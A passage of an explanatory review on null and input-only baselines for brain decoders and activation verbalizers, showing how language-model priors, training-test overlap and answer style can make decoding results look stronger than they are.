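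The choice of null matters just as much for longer texts. Ye and colleagues had BrainLLM reconstruct a ten-minute story from scans alone, using its own earlier output as the preceding text. It scored about 25% on BLEU-1 for each of three participants, compared with 14.2% for its null, a language model without brain data. Tang and colleagues' method scored between 23% and 25% on the same story, but its null scored 19.1% because its language model had been trained on similar stories. BrainLLM's gain over its null was about twice as large, but the final scores were nearly the same, so much of the extra gain reflects its null's lower score.

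### Tests that reuse sentences from training

Other decoders have scored much higher on brain recordings than on noise, but on sentences that also appeared in their training data. *NeuSpeech* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapted Whisper, a speech recognition model, to MEG recordings of people listening to stories. Without teacher forcing, the model scored 57.68% on BLEU-1 with MEG input and zero with noise.

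The dataset had only 661 different sentences. The researchers split the data by recording, with 23,339 examples for training, so each sentence appeared in the training set about 35 times on average, and almost every test sentence also appeared there. The decoder could therefore succeed by recognizing which of the 661 sentences a person had heard and outputting the memorized text. That requires real information from the brain, up to about 9.4 bits per sentence, but it is closer to Kay and colleagues' identification task than to decoding new text.

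The score of zero is also a poor estimate of what the decoder would score from its prior alone. With noise as input, the output contained only 1.5% of the words in the correct sentences, so the decoder wrote almost nothing. It had stopped working as a language model, which makes the drop in score on noise hard to interpret. With shuffled MEG, it would probably have written fluent sentences from the training set, and some of their words would have matched by chance.

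Zhang and colleagues deliberately repeated sentences in their benchmark, COFETT. They argue that earlier datasets failed because EEG changes from one session to the next, even when the same person thinks of the same sentence. Two participants, selected from seven volunteers for their scores on an attention test, attended four sessions a day for eight days. In each trial, they read a short Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it the same way, as if about to say it. They repeated one set of sentences four times over the first four days and another set 16 times over the last four. The researchers analyzed the recall phase and used different sessions for training and testing.

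They also changed the scoring by training the models to predict a sentence's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measuring the correlation between the predicted and correct vectors. On COFETT, the eight models' correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG input and from 0.01 to 0.07 with noise input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that EEG contains decodable information about language and that converting EEG to text is feasible.

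The evidence for text is much weaker. Without teacher forcing, the models' written output scored about as well with noise as with EEG. Wang and Ji's decoder, for example, scored 14.36% on BLEU-1 with EEG and 14.18% with noise. The noise correlations for COFETT are identical, to the last digit, to those for ZuCo, which has different sentences in a different language. A separate run should have produced slightly different numbers, so the size of the gap between EEG and noise is uncertain.

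The advantage in correlation also depended on repetition. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repeated sentences with new ones and kept the total recording time the same, the correlation for Wang and Ji's decoder fell from 0.149 to 0.060, almost equal to its noise score. The other models also fell to near their noise scores. The researchers argue that repetition helps a model separate the stable, language-related part of the EEG from everything that varies. But the models may also have learned to recognize individual sentences, which would not help them with new ones.

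A direct comparison of the recordings suggests that the language-related part of the signal is weak. On a measure of shared structure, two recordings of the same person on different days scored 18.3% if the sentence was the same and 17.7% if it was different. Recordings made close together in time scored 21.7% and 21.5%, respectively. The time of recording affected similarity far more than the sentence did. Between different people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less similar than recordings of different sentences.

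Zhang and colleagues also roughly estimated how much data EEG decoding would need to match machine translation. Embeddings of the same sentence in two languages correlate at about 0.85, and their best result was 0.17. If the correlation kept rising linearly, each participant would have to repeat every sentence about 700 times.

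## How much of a brain reconstruction comes from the scan, 2023–2026

BrainLLM performed slightly but significantly better when given the right scan, but this did not show how much of its output came from the brain. Researchers who reconstruct pictures faced the same problem in 2023, when their decoders began turning fMRI recordings into sharp, realistic images.

### From a scan to a realistic picture

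Two decoders from that year, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one by Ozcelik and VanRullen called Brain-Diffuser, work in much the same way. Both used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people looked at photographs of everyday scenes for up to 30,000 trials each. The decoders follow three steps:

1. A linear regression uses voxel activity to predict a vector that encodes the picture's rough appearance. An image-compression network expands this vector into a draft.
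2. Other regressions predict vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These vectors represent what the picture shows, such as a giraffe in a field.
3. A diffusion model, which has learned to make images by removing noise in many small steps, reworks the draft to fit the CLIP vectors.

The predicted vectors, or latent features, leave many details unspecified. The diffusion model acts as the decoder's prior, filling in those details with whatever is typical of its training images. Nishimoto and colleagues' averages of 100 film clips were blurred where the clips differed, but a diffusion model produces a sharp picture even when the evidence is weak.

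*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) explains why these pictures were so convincing. People believed that realistic images were hard to produce from brain activity and that a good decoder would produce them. If both beliefs are true, realism is good evidence of accuracy, but diffusion models made the first one false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates the change with invented numbers. If 95% of accurate reconstructions look realistic and so do 90% of inaccurate ones, realism multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is accurate by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the test is instead whether a reconstruction identifies the right picture among 100 candidates, and 90% of accurate reconstructions pass but only 1% of inaccurate ones do, passing multiplies the odds by 90.

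### Overlap between training and test pictures

The second calculation assumes that an inaccurate reconstruction does no better than chance, and whether that is true depends on the test pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP vectors of the NSD captions and found only about 40 clusters, most of which they could describe in a word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures, and many closely resembled particular training pictures in subject and layout. A decoder could therefore succeed by recognizing the cluster and letting the diffusion model draw a typical example. Shirakawa and colleagues describe the results as largely a combination of "classification" and "hallucination".

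To test this, they ran both methods on Deeprecon, whose test set contains artificial shapes and photographs from categories absent from the training set. The reconstructions were much worse. When the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced realistic images that looked nothing like it. An older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match those decoded from the brain scan, worked on both datasets.

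That comparison has weaknesses. Two of the critics, Majima and Kamitani, had helped develop iCNN. Deeprecon also has about 8,000 recordings per person, compared with NSD's 30,000, so the decoders might have failed because they had less data.

An experiment within NSD rules out this explanation. The researchers removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and compared the result with training on an equally large set that included the cluster. Without the cluster, cluster identification accuracy fell sharply, often to 0%, which is below the 2.5% expected from guessing. The decoder assigned the scans to clusters in its training data instead.

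Yet pairwise identification, a common measure of reconstruction quality, often stayed above chance in the same experiment. This measure checks whether a prediction is closer to the right picture than to one other test picture. Suppose a test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder recovers the category but nothing else. It will be right half the time when the other picture belongs to the same category and a fraction q of the time when it doesn't, so its expected accuracy is

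accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

If the decoder always tells categories apart (q = 1), it scores 75% with two categories and about 99% with 40. These scores don't measure whether the decoder recovered the details of a particular giraffe.

Takagi and Nishimoto had also generated five images per scan and shown the one most similar to the correct photograph. When Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with randomly shuffled brain data, they still obtained convincing examples. Choosing the image closest to the photograph from a set of five can add up to 2.3 bits of information about the photograph, none of it from the brain. Takagi and Nishimoto later chose at random which images to show.

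### Why a decoder returns to its training pictures

The regression step helps to explain why decoders fail on new categories. For a new scan, a linear regression trained on N pictures predicts the feature vector

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the feature vectors of the training pictures and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the new scan and the training scans. Every prediction is a mixture of vectors from the training set. If those vectors form a few clusters, the predictions tend to stay near them, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. The formula doesn't strictly rule out new content, because a large enough set of vectors can be mixed to give any vector. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, point out that the practical limit comes from regularization, the penalty that keeps a regression from fitting noise. It makes the predictions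 favor the main directions in which the training vectors vary.

More varied training pictures can fix this. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and increased the number of clusters. With enough clusters, the regression could identify one that was not in the training data. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training set has to cover the main directions of variation but not every combination of them.

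Later papers build on this diagnosis and look for remedies. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) studies sparse regressions, in which each feature depends on only some of the voxels. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) notes that most of the recent decoding work does not address concepts missing from the training set. It defines these concepts by human annotations instead of clusters, measures whether the decoder recovers the concept itself, and proposes a remedy that requires no new scans.

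### Squeezing the scan through a bottleneck

Testing a decoder on new content shows whether it can go beyond its training set, but not how much of the scan it uses. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this by compressing each scan into a short list of numbers and giving the decoder only that list. They trained the compression, a linear map, to preserve the information most useful for reconstruction, and repeated the experiment with lists of different lengths.

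They also measured a floor and a ceiling for each method. For the floor, they trained and tested the decoder on random numbers, as in Jo and colleagues' noise control. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the latent features of the correct picture instead of features predicted from brain data. The table shows approximate results for Brain-Diffuser, which normally uses about 14,000 voxels. The last column gives performance with a list of 50 numbers as a share of the original.

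| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Share kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (similarity as people judge it) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Brain-Diffuser reaches a CLIP similarity of 0.48 without any brain data, so that score is not evidence of partial success. An SSIM of 0.28, on a scale that goes up to 1, is nearly the best this generator can do even with perfect input. Shirakawa and colleagues found the same limit when they looked at the images. Given the true features, the two diffusion-based methods produced images with the right subject that didn't closely resemble the original, a mismatch that better brain decoding could not correct.

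Mayo and colleagues conclude that the decoders use relatively little of the scan and that many of the details come from the diffusion model. But comparing 50 numbers with 14,000 voxels exaggerates how little of the scan is used, because each number can combine activity from all the voxels and many voxels carry overlapping information. The researchers estimate that the scans vary in about 2,257 independent directions, and some of that variation is presumably noise.

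The number of bits the list can carry also depends on how noisy its numbers are and how independently they vary. If the noise in each of 50 independent numbers were as strong as the signal, the list could carry up to 25 bits, enough to pick one picture out of 33 million. But Brain-Diffuser's list varied in only about 16 independent directions. At the same noise level, these would carry up to eight bits, enough to pick one picture out of 256. That is more than is needed to pick one of the 40 clusters, but far too little to specify a photograph.

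The list's content matters as well as its length. Very short lists were enough to recover brightness, contrast and edge strength, and longer lists improved these little, but identifying the main object required more numbers. The compression relied mostly on early visual areas, even when the list was long. *Neurons++* (2026) takes a related approach, perturbing the fMRI input and removing or amplifying individual brain regions to test whether the output depends on them.

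Mayo and colleagues applied the same test to Tang and colleagues' text decoder, which uses about 90,000 numbers from the whole brain. When limited to 1,000 numbers, the decoder kept 50% of its performance on BERTScore and 26% on BLEU. Those 1,000 numbers varied in only 5 to 20 independent directions. The percentages are less reliable than those for pictures because the full decoder already scored close to its floor.

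### Bits per scan in text decoding

Tang and Huth had meanwhile found a way to measure the brain's contribution to text in bits. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, used the encoding model to rank the right passage among more than 140,000 others by how well each predicted the scan. Their measure is

LogRank = log₂(rank of the right passage)

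A rank of 1 gives zero, meaning no information is missing. Choosing one of 140,000 passages takes about 17.1 bits, so if the right passage ranks eighth, three bits are missing and the scan has supplied about 14.1. The language model that proposes words is not used in the ranking, so its fluency cannot raise the score.

For one of three participants, an encoding model based on GPT extracted an average of 11.1 bits from each brain volume, which the scanner records every two seconds. That is equivalent to picking one passage out of about 2,200. A model based on Llama-2 extracted 13.9 bits, equivalent to picking one out of about 15,000. The researchers estimate that a perfect encoding model would add at least 2.7 bits, and a better model of the noise at least 1.2.

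These figures don't show that the decoder writes 13.9 bits' worth of correct text every two seconds. Successive volumes reflect overlapping words, so adding up their bits would count some information twice. As in Kay and colleagues' test, the right passage is also always on the list, whereas the decoder may never produce it when writing its own text. Most of the other passages on the list were probably about different subjects, which would have made the right one easier to identify.

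Antonello and colleagues also improved the decoded text. They trained up to 50 slightly different encoding models, decoded the scan with each, and searched for the text closest in meaning to all the results. Together with Llama-2, this raised the average BERTScore from 16.0 to 23.0 standard deviations above that of text GPT generated without the scan. GPT proposed the words throughout, so the gain cannot come from a better proposal model. But the text generated without the scan was apparently not combined in this way. Combining results may favor generic sentences, which might score higher even without brain data.

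Changing only the prior can also improve the text. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), the language model produced better sentences from the same recordings when it was told that a patient was communicating than when it was given more generic prompts.

Even a ranking test can mislead if the language model contributes to the ranking. Suvakovic and Grant-Richards (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, connected fMRI recordings to a small Llama model that picked the right answer from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time. It scored almost the same when the researchers replaced the recordings with zeros. Chance is 1% only if the scan is the only clue to the right answer, but the preceding words, for example, could also make the right continuation easy to recognize.

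### Descriptions of silent videos

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded text from people who were watching videos without sound. Six participants viewed 2,180 short clips, for which other people had written 20 captions each. A language model converted the captions into feature vectors, and linear regressions learned to predict these vectors from fMRI. To describe a new scan, a program started from a meaningless placeholder and repeated three steps 100 times:

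1. It hid words in the current descriptions or inserted gaps between them.
2. A second language model, trained to fill in missing words, suggested new versions.
3. The program kept the versions whose features best matched those decoded from the scan.

The descriptions identified the right video among 100 about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When participants recalled the videos with their eyes closed, the highest individual accuracy was nearly 40%. Both results used scans averaged over five repetitions.

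Leaving out the brain's language areas hardly changed the result for viewed videos. This suggests the decoder didn't depend on participants silently describing the scene, but it doesn't show how much of each sentence came from the scan.

Horikawa therefore shuffled the words in the descriptions to test whether the scan also contributed the relationships that word order expresses, such as which animal eats which in "a bird eats a snake". Shuffled descriptions still identified many videos, so the words alone carried much of the information. But shuffling made it harder to tell the right video's captions from those of other videos, even when only the nouns changed places.

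Shuffling also reduced the match with the features decoded from the scan, but this is weaker evidence because the program had selected the original wording to maximize that match.

In another control, Horikawa trained the regressions on captions with shuffled words. The program then wrote incoherent text, so the second language model cannot have imposed grammatical order by itself. The order could still come from the training captions, since regressions trained on ordinary sentences predict mixtures of those sentences' features. If the decoder could recover only a man, a dog and biting from the scan, it would probably write that the dog bit the man. Horikawa acknowledges that the method has not been tested on unusual scenes such as a man biting a dog. Pairs of videos with the same participants in opposite roles would directly test whether the scan supplies who did what to whom.

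### Controls matched on category

Comparing against shuffled scans has the same weakness for pictures as for text, because a decoder that recognizes only the category can still score higher with the right scan. Zhang, Liang and Zhou therefore propose a measure they call neural dependence. Like Ye and colleagues, they subtract the score with a wrong scan from the score with the right one, but they use two kinds of wrong scan, one from any other picture and one from a different picture in the same category.

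Suppose a decoder scores 0.80 with the correct brain scan for a picture of a giraffe, 0.75 with the scan for a picture of another giraffe, and 0.50 with the scan for an unrelated picture. Its dependence on the scan is 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from the category and 0.05 from information specific to this giraffe. The same control would suit text decoders. Zhang, Liang and Zhou have proposed the measure but not yet validated it on independent data, and even a positive difference within a category would not confirm every detail in the picture.

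They also checked ten studies of imagined visual content. One fully reported a suitable control of this general kind, and five did so partly. None reported how well the generator worked with perfect input or how much the training and test pictures overlapped, although several predate these concerns.

Imagined pictures are a demanding test because the decoders learn only from scans of people looking at pictures. Zhang, Liang and Zhou compiled results from two studies in which human raters compared two reconstructions by the same decoder, one from the right scan and one from another, and chose the better match. The same generator made both, so neither had an advantage in realism. For complex scenes that people saw, the decoder MindEye2 scored 91% and Brain-Diffuser 88%, with chance at 50%. When people imagined such scenes, MindEye2 fell to 65% and Brain-Diffuser to 83%.

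## The first activation verbalizers and the input-only baseline, 2024–2025

Researchers published the first general-purpose activation verbalizers in early 2024 and mostly judged them by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Those scores were hard to interpret without an input-only baseline. Li and colleagues supplied one in September 2025, in a paper later published at ICML 2026. Using only the input text, their baseline matched the best verbalizer on six standard fact tasks.

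### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, described a general procedure with four steps:

1. The target model processes a text, such as a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the United States. The researchers copy its activation at one layer and one token, here "States".
2. If necessary, a mapping converts the activation into a vector that suits the verbalizer.
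3. The verbalizer starts to process a new prompt, such as "The largest city in x", up to a chosen layer.
4. The researchers replace the verbalizer's activation for "x" with the copied one. The verbalizer then resumes and writes a continuation.

In most of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiments, one model served as both target and verbalizer, so the method needed no training. The new prompt doesn't name the country, so the verbalizer can only get it from the activation. But the activation doesn't have to contain "New York City", because, as they point out, the layers after the insertion can add information. A correct answer therefore shows only that the verbalizer can work it out from the activation, which may not have stored it.

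One of their examples follows the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the early layers of Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. Given the activation from either of the first two layers, the verbalizer described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 it described Diana, including her dates and her humanitarian work. The sequence suggests the model assembles the name gradually, starting from its last word. The dates are weaker evidence about layer 6, because a verbalizer that had recovered only the name could have added them from its own knowledge.

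In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time. Their prompt asks the model to summarize a message, but has five placeholder tokens in place of the message. They replaced all five with the activation at the third layer of Llama-2-Chat 70B and had the model write the summary.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may represent the whole statement or only the mountain. They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

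relevancy = p(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − p(word | prompt, earlier words)

This is a no-signal baseline for single words. If the model would write "tourist" with probability 0.6 with or without the activation, the word's relevancy is zero. The score can miss real content, since an activation might represent tourism even when "Mount Everest" already makes "tourist" likely.

### Training a verbalizer on questions and answers

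A language model without special training has never had to interpret activations inserted into its prompt. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained one to answer open-ended questions about activations. They also called this task LatentQA, and they named their training method latent interpretation tuning. The method resembles how developers train a language model to answer questions about pictures.

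Another language model writes the training data, which consists of instructions that give the target model a particular character or goal, along with questions and answers about those instructions. One question asks how the assistant will express itself, and the answer is that it will be creative and use metaphors from art and design. The target model processes the instructions, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15. They insert these activations at the first layer of the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, and train the decoder to answer the questions correctly.

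A decoder could take a shortcut here by working out the words of the instructions and answering from those. Pan and colleagues tried to prevent this by masking some of the activations during training. Masking makes the shortcut harder but can't rule it out, because activations at later positions also carry information about earlier words.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says this training solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but lists generalization to new kinds of content as an open challenge. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced verbalizers with much more varied training, describes earlier verbalizers as narrowly trained and tested.

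### What the early tests scored

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Patchscopes on 12 kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, a company's chief executive or the color of a fruit. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the activation. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of the 12 and significantly worse on one. It scored 47.8% on chief executives, while the probe scored 5.0%.

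Three features of this test favored Patchscopes or made its score hard to interpret. First, a probe can only give answers that occurred in its training data, a serious handicap when almost every company has a different chief executive. Second, the probe had one guess, while the researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. Third, they kept only the facts that GPT-J, the model under study, already completed correctly from a written prompt. This sensibly excluded facts the model didn't know, but it also means that an input-only baseline, if they had run one on those prompts, would have scored 100% by construction.

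Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on short passages from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each passage described a series of actions, and the verbalizer had to say which of two states an object was in at the end. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which was about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Chen and colleagues concluded that the descriptions were faithful to the information in the activations. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, though, and the same model could also have answered the question directly from the passage.

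Pan and colleagues reused some of the Patchscopes fact tasks. They also tested whether their decoder could uncover a hidden system prompt (the developer's instructions that a user doesn't see), and compared the decoder with GPT-4, which had no access to the activations. They argued that the decoder's good scores ruled out hallucination, but this follows only if a decoder could not have reached the same scores another way.

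### Older checks on language tests

Researchers had met this problem before in natural language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. A test of inference should require both sentences, so *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposes hiding the premise and measuring how well a system does with the hypothesis alone.

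*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows that the people paid to write the hypotheses left clues to the correct labels in their wording. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradictory hypothesis is that she is not taking money for them, and the neutral one adds that she sells them to help provide for her family. Writers often used "not" for contradictions and added a purpose for neutral sentences, so a basic text classifier could label many examples correctly without seeing the premises.

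Probes raised a related worry, because a powerful probe might learn a task by itself rather than find the answer in the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed it with a second task whose labels are random. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these labels, and a probe can only memorize them word by word. They defined

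selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two probes of the language model ELMo predicted real parts of speech almost equally well, with 97.3% accuracy for a small neural network and 97.2% for a linear probe. On random labels, the network scored 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%. The network's selectivity, the difference between its two scores, was therefore only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe, so its high accuracy on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence of what ELMo represented. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy.

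Control tasks have their own weakness, which is that a probe's score depends on the activation as well as the probe. A probe can memorize a label for "dog" only if the activation reveals that the word is "dog". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds. A prompted language model scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, contrary to the paper's other evidence. Researchers still use adapted versions of control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe can't succeed by recognizing the position.

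### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues adapted the hypothesis-only check to verbalizers. They used six of the fact tasks from the earlier papers and two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. In the main tests, the same model served as target and verbalizer. For the input-only baseline, the model read the original text and the question but received no activations. An output counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

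The table shows accuracy (%) with Llama. The verbalizers' scores are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

| Task | Input-only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 79 | 31 |
| Food's country of origin | 58 | 45 | 21 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 41 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 73 |
| Product's maker | 67 | 67 | 32 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 41 | 28 |
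| Average | 64 | 64 | 38 |

The LatentQA decoder did significantly better than the baseline on the two athlete tasks. Its answers were also shorter because it had learned during training to be brief, whereas an ordinary chat model may not reach the answer within 20 tokens. But on Ministral, the decoder was two points ahead of the baseline on positions and five behind on sports, and it averaged 61% against the baseline's 68%.

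The Patchscopes figure is less certain. When Li and colleagues ran the same test sequentially instead of in parallel on several processors, the average rose from 38% to 49%. That was still below the baseline, but an 11-point change from a detail that shouldn't matter makes small differences between methods hard to trust.

### What a tie with the baseline means

The LatentQA decoder appears to have used the activations despite the tie. Its question was "The official currency of x", with the letter x in place of the country, so without the activation it could only have guessed. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that guessing would score low. A Ministral decoder trained on Llama's activations, which it did not learn to interpret well, averaged about 8% on the six tasks. It still wrote fluent answers. For example, given activations from a text about paella, it answered that the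 dish came from Japan.

The tie shows that the task can't distinguish text inversion from a report of the target model's own answer. Because the decoder began as a copy of the target model, both produce much the same answers. The input-only baseline is in effect the target model answering the question itself, so a decoder that reported the target model's knowledge perfectly would also tie with the baseline.

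The table sets out what to expect from each source of answers on these fact tasks.

| Source of the answer | If the activation is removed | Compared with the input-only baseline | On facts only the target model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the prior | Score stays the same | Lower | Wrong |
| The input text, recovered from the activation | Score falls | About equal | Wrong |
| The target model's own answer | Score falls | About equal | Right |

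Only the last column distinguishes text inversion from a report of what the target model knows. Later studies instead used the same baseline to measure how well a reader can predict a model's behavior from the transcript alone.

### Recovering the text first

Li and colleagues next tested whether text inversion could work in practice. They trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, using up to 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search data. Then they applied this model to the fact tasks, which were not in its training data, and gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model.

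With the activations from every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95.5 out of 100 on BLEU. The model that answered from these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder and the model that read the original text. Unlike SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' search algorithm, this trained network wrote the text directly, which is closer to what a verbalizer might learn to do.

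Reconstructions from a single activation, which is all that Patchscopes receives, were much poorer. The best inverter, a smaller model called T5, scored only 13.3 on BLEU. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and changed a release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23 of the same year. The activation preserved the kind of sentence, but the inverter confabulated a plausible stadium and date, even though it was trained only to copy the input exactly.

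Even so, a model that answered from T5's reconstructions averaged about 31% on the fact tasks. Patchscopes averaged 38%, but it used activations from 15 layers and had an attempt at every layer of the verbalizer. When Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to layer-15 activations inserted at the verbalizer's first layer, it averaged about 10%.

These results show that text inversion is sufficient to explain the LatentQA decoder's scores on these tasks, but the decoder may have used a different process that produces the same number of correct answers.

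### Invented people

To separate the two routes, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model knew and the verbalizer did not. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers trained target models on these texts. They called the dataset PersonaQA and made three versions:

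- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the attributes among the people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are new. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target model then read "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbalizer received the target model's activations and a question about that person. The verbalizer had not read any of the biographies. The table gives Llama's accuracy (%) on three of the six attributes.

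| Version | Method | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Input-only | 36 | 22 | 11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 17 | 40 | 42 |
| Original | LatentQA decoder | 72 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Input-only | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled | LatentQA decoder | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Fantasy | All three methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original version, the LatentQA decoder was twice as accurate as the input-only baseline at naming countries. But its accuracy fell from 72% to 3% when the attributes no longer fit the names, which suggests that its advantage did not come from privileged information.

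Li and colleagues then compared the decoder's answers for the shuffled target model with the original attributes, and 94% of the countries matched. The target model had been trained on hundreds of texts in which Mohammad Aziz was French, but the decoder still gave the country that the name suggested. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a verbalizer can take a name from the activation and supply the rest itself. The evidence would be stronger with a check that the shuffled target model had learned its new facts, because a model that still associated the name with Pakistan might also have produced this result. Li and colleagues report such checks only for the fantasy version.

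The decoder's lead over the baseline on the original version therefore probably did not come from access to the target model's knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the decoder's concise answers helped. The effect was extreme with Ministral, where the decoder named the right country every time and the baseline only 3% of the time, mostly because the baseline refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit with conversational text. An input-only baseline needs the same training in answering briefly as the verbalizer for the comparison to measure more than answer style.

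The wording of a question can also override the activation. In one test, the target model processed a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When the question asked for the official currency and hinted that it "must be" the shekel, the LatentQA decoder answered that it was. When the question tentatively suggested the forint, the decoder answered that it was the New Zealand dollar. Harmless rewording also lowered the decoder's accuracy, by about four points on average across four paraphrases, and one paraphrase caused a much larger drop on the food task.

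### Why the fantasy version scored zero

The scores on the fantasy version were zero even though the target model had learned most of the facts. When completing statements about the invented people, it got 86% of the countries and 68% of the sports right, while an untrained model got none. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers may be limited to their own knowledge of the world.

The result is also compatible with other explanations. To answer correctly, the verbalizer had to write a word it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball", so it might have detected that the person played an unusual ball game and still scored zero.

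The facts may also have been missing from the activations. A model that can complete a sentence with a person's favorite sport may not retrieve that fact at every mention of the person's name. It may do so only when the text requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not. The researchers could have tested this with a probe, provided it did better on the real attributes than on a control task with randomly reassigned ones.

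### When the verbalizer knows the invented world

Li and colleagues removed the vocabulary problem in a further experiment with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people and at most ten options for each attribute. They trained the target model on all 200 people and the verbalizer on a subset, then tested the verbalizer on people outside that subset. They also trained a linear probe on the target model's activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40.

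The second condition used the same verbalizer, but the target model was an ordinary Llama that had no information about the invented people. A verbalizer that used only information stored in the target model should then have scored zero. The table gives the range of accuracy (%) across the six attributes, with the average in brackets.

| Who had learned about the invented world | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Linear probe |
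|---|---|---|---|
| Target model and verbalizer | 18–47 (35) | 15–33 (24) | 18–38 (25) |
| Verbalizer only | 24–50 (37) | 12–45 (27) | Not tested |

Taking away the target model's knowledge did not lower the scores. Li and colleagues infer that the verbalizers were using their own knowledge in both conditions, and that this can create an illusion of interpretability when the verbalizer and target have matching knowledge. The comparison shows that the scores in the first row are not evidence that the verbalizers read the target model. It is less clear whether the answers came from facts stored in the verbalizer, because guessing could explain much of the scores in both rows.

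The LatentQA decoder averaged 24%, while guessing among ten equally common options would score 10%. Always giving the most common option would also score 24% if that option applied to 24% of the people. Li and colleagues don't report how common each option was or how well this strategy would do. The verbalizer had learned which foods and sports exist in the invented world, and that alone may have been enough to produce its score.

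The second row doesn't look like simple recall either. Li and colleagues describe the names in that condition as ones the verbalizer knew. After reading the biographies, but before its training as a decoder, the same model could recall 93% of the favorite foods and 97% of the favorite sports it had learned. As a LatentQA decoder, it scored 45% on foods and 26% on sports.

Patchscopes had a further advantage, since one right answer among its 32 outputs was enough. If a method makes k independent guesses among m equally common options, its chance of at least one success is

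1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

With ten options, the chance that at least one random guess is right is 34% after four guesses, about the average score for Patchscopes, and 97% after 32. These figures are only a rough guide, because Patchscopes' outputs were not independent and many presumably named none of the options. Li and colleagues tested the effect directly on the shuffled dataset by asking an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without any activations and counting a success if any answer was right. It scored 19% on both sports and board games, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success on those attributes required no information from the activations.

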